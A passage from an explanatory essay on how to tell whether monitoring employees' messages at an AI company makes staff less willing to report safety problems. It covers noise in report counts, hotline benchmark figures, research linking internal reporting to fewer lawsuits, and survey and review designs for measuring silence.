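A company that starts reading employees' messages might check for harm by comparing the number of safety reports before and after. Suppose employees notice 200 problems a year and report 60% of them.

| | Problems noticed | Share voiced | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before monitoring | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| After monitoring, with more problems | 240 | 50% | 120 |
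| After monitoring, with the same problems | 200 | 50% | 100 |

In the second row, the count hasn't changed, but employees now keep quiet about 120 problems instead of 80. This could easily happen at a fast-growing company, because more projects produce more problems.

The fall of 20 in the third row could also be due to chance. If reports arise independently, a yearly count typically varies by about its square root. The difference between a year averaging 120 reports and one averaging 100 typically varies by √(120 + 100), or about 15. Even if nothing about the company had changed, the count would rise or fall by 20 or more nearly one time in five. Real counts probably vary more, since several people may report the same fault.

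### How to read hotline numbers

Companies that sell reporting systems publish benchmarks, which can make a count of reports seem more informative than it is. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organizations received in 2025. The median organization received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, and the middle 80% ranged from 0.3 to 13.6. If an AI company with 4,000 employees went from 120 reports a year to 100, its rate would fall from 3 to 2.5 per 100 employees. Both rates are above the median and well within the middle 80%, so comparing them with the benchmark would not reveal that employees were reporting less.

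The rate also depends on what an organization counts. Organizations that counted only hotline calls and web forms had a median of 1.06, while those that also counted emails and conversations with managers had a median of 2.36. A company could therefore appear to have a more open culture just because it started logging conversations.

NAVEX excludes organizations with fewer than 10 reports, which raises the rates for small ones. An organization with 500 employees appears in the data only if it receives at least 2 reports per 100 employees. The median rate was 3.27 for organizations with fewer than 2,500 employees and closer to 1 for all the larger groups. A small AI company that compared itself with the small organizations in the data might seem to have an unusually low reporting rate when it did not.

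Most of these reports have little to do with the engineer's kind of concern. Nearly half were about workplace conduct, such as rudeness or discrimination, and only 0.69% were about product quality and safety. At the median reporting rate, a company with 4,000 employees would receive 66 reports a year, but only about one every two years would be about product quality and safety. An AI company would probably receive more safety reports than that, but it still needs to count them separately from complaints about workplace conduct.

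A high number of reports can be a good sign, though. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, summarizes their study of reports from the internal systems of more than 900 public companies. They measured how actively each company used its system, partly by the number of reports from employees. The table shows how lawsuits differed when use was one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average company and one in the top sixth.

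| Period | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Next year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Next three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

The three-year figures cover only lawsuits large enough to be material to the company. According to U4, an anti-corruption resource center, the 2020 version of the research also linked more internal reports to fewer and smaller government fines.

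Stubben and Welch argue that reports help managers deal with problems before they become lawsuits. Companies that used their internal reporting systems more faced fewer lawsuits, which is evidence against the idea that more reports simply mean more problems. Their explanation is plausible, but well-run companies may both encourage reports and face fewer lawsuits for other reasons. The companies with heavier use were also older and more profitable, and those with weak corporate governance used their systems less. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of AI safety, because a misleading safety score may never lead to one.

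They found no evidence that heavier use of internal reporting systems was associated with more reports to regulators. This counts against the worry that encouraging employees to complain internally will lead more of them to complain to regulators. It gives less support to the hope that a heavily used hotline will reduce those outside complaints.

An article on NAVEX's website says many executive teams told researchers that their goal was zero reports. A company can easily reach that goal by not telling employees that the reporting system exists. In a company of several thousand people, a count near zero is therefore more worrying than a high one, though neither measures fear.

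Low numbers of retaliation complaints are just as hard to interpret. NAVEX classified 1.2% of reports as about retaliation, and investigators upheld 16% of those that reached a conclusion, compared with a median of 44% for all allegations. Someone who has suffered retaliation for one report may see little point in making another through the same system. NAVEX warns that a low number of these reports doesn't necessarily mean the risk is low.

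### Better tests

Outsiders can't settle the question by reading companies' policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on their "speak-up culture" using their published safety documents. It gave Microsoft 75%, quoting the company's promise of reporting channels that offer anonymity and protection from retaliation. The tests below instead measure what employees do or recall doing, though all of them are difficult in a company of a few thousand people.

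The company could stagger monitoring by starting to read messages in a randomly chosen half of its teams in January and in the rest in July. This would give the best evidence of whether monitoring causes a change, because growth or a frightening news story would affect both halves. But if the whole company receives 120 reports a year, each half would make only about 30 in six months. If monitoring cut the share of concerns voiced from 60% to 50%, the monitored half would make 25 reports, five fewer than the other half, but the two would typically differ by about seven by chance. The researchers would therefore need to count something more frequent than formal reports, such as objections in meetings about test designs. Employees in different teams also message one another, so monitoring one half would affect the other and make the effect look smaller than it is.

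**Surveys by outsiders.** A university could ask employees whether they had noticed a serious problem in the past six months and whether they had told anyone who could act on it. The answers would rely on memory, but they would include concerns that nobody reported. If half of 4,000 employees replied and a tenth of those had noticed a problem, only 200 people could say whether they had told someone. Two surveys of that size would have only about an even chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share who had. The most frightened people may not reply, and publishing results for small teams could expose someone.

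**Garbled questions.** Survey software that randomly changes some "no" answers to "yes" might help more employees who fear retaliation answer honestly. Suppose 2,000 employees reply, 10% of them have kept quiet out of fear, and the software has a 20% chance of changing each "no" to "yes". The survey would estimate the share who kept quiet to within about 2.5 percentage points. In a department of 50 people, the margin would be about 16 points, so the survey could show that the company had a problem but not which departments had it. Engineers may also want to inspect the software before they trust it.

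If employees become more afraid of their managers but still trust the hotline, a larger share of reports should be anonymous. But the share may fall if they stop trusting the hotline too. The median share in NAVEX's data is 55%, and Safecall (2026), another hotline provider, reports that 56% of its cases were anonymous. The middle 80% of NAVEX's organizations ranged from 12% to 84%, so a company learns more from changes in its own share than from comparing itself with the median. The share also varies by channel, with a median of 71% for web forms and 3% for channels such as email and conversations, so a new web form could raise it without anyone becoming more afraid.

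Some managers may dismiss anonymous reports as malicious. In a survey of 2,200 companies in seven countries, EQS Group's *Nearly 40% of Companies Have Experienced Organizational Misconduct* (2025) found that about 11% of reports to US companies were abusive, whether or not the company allowed anonymous reports. The companies themselves judged which reports were abusive, and EQS sells reporting systems.

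The time between an incident and a report may be an earlier sign of hesitation. The median in NAVEX's data is eight days, and five for reports about the environment, health and safety. At a company with only a few dozen reports a year, one old case can change the average considerably. The measure also leaves out people who never report.

**Follow-up of known problems.** When a serious fault comes to light, an independent reviewer could ask who had known about it, when they found out, and whom they told. This is the most direct measure of silence, because the reviewer starts with a problem known to exist. Suppose the share of people who spoke up fell from 60% to 50% after monitoring began. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, reviewers would need about 385 people who knew of a problem before monitoring began and another 385 who knew of one afterward. If the company finds 20 such faults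 a year and five people knew about each, finding enough people would take nearly four years for each period.

People would also have to admit that they had kept quiet. They might do so if the reviewer could offer protection similar to what pilots get for reporting their own mistakes. Access logs could show who had opened the relevant files, but using them this way might confirm employees' fears about what the logs are for. The review would still miss problems that nobody ever discovers, including those that stay hidden because employees keep quiet.

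Employees may be franker in exit interviews about what they withheld, because they no longer have a job to lose. But they may still want a good reference, hold shares in the company or have signed an agreement not to criticize it, and in a company of this size a detailed answer can identify someone even without a name. An outsider could interview them six months after they leave and include people whom the company dismissed. Employees who leave may be unhappier than those who stay, so the interviews are more useful for learning why people kept quiet than for estimating how many did.

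Several AI companies could ask the same questions and pool their results, which would help with small sample sizes. They would first have to agree on what counts as a safety concern and let someone else publish the results.
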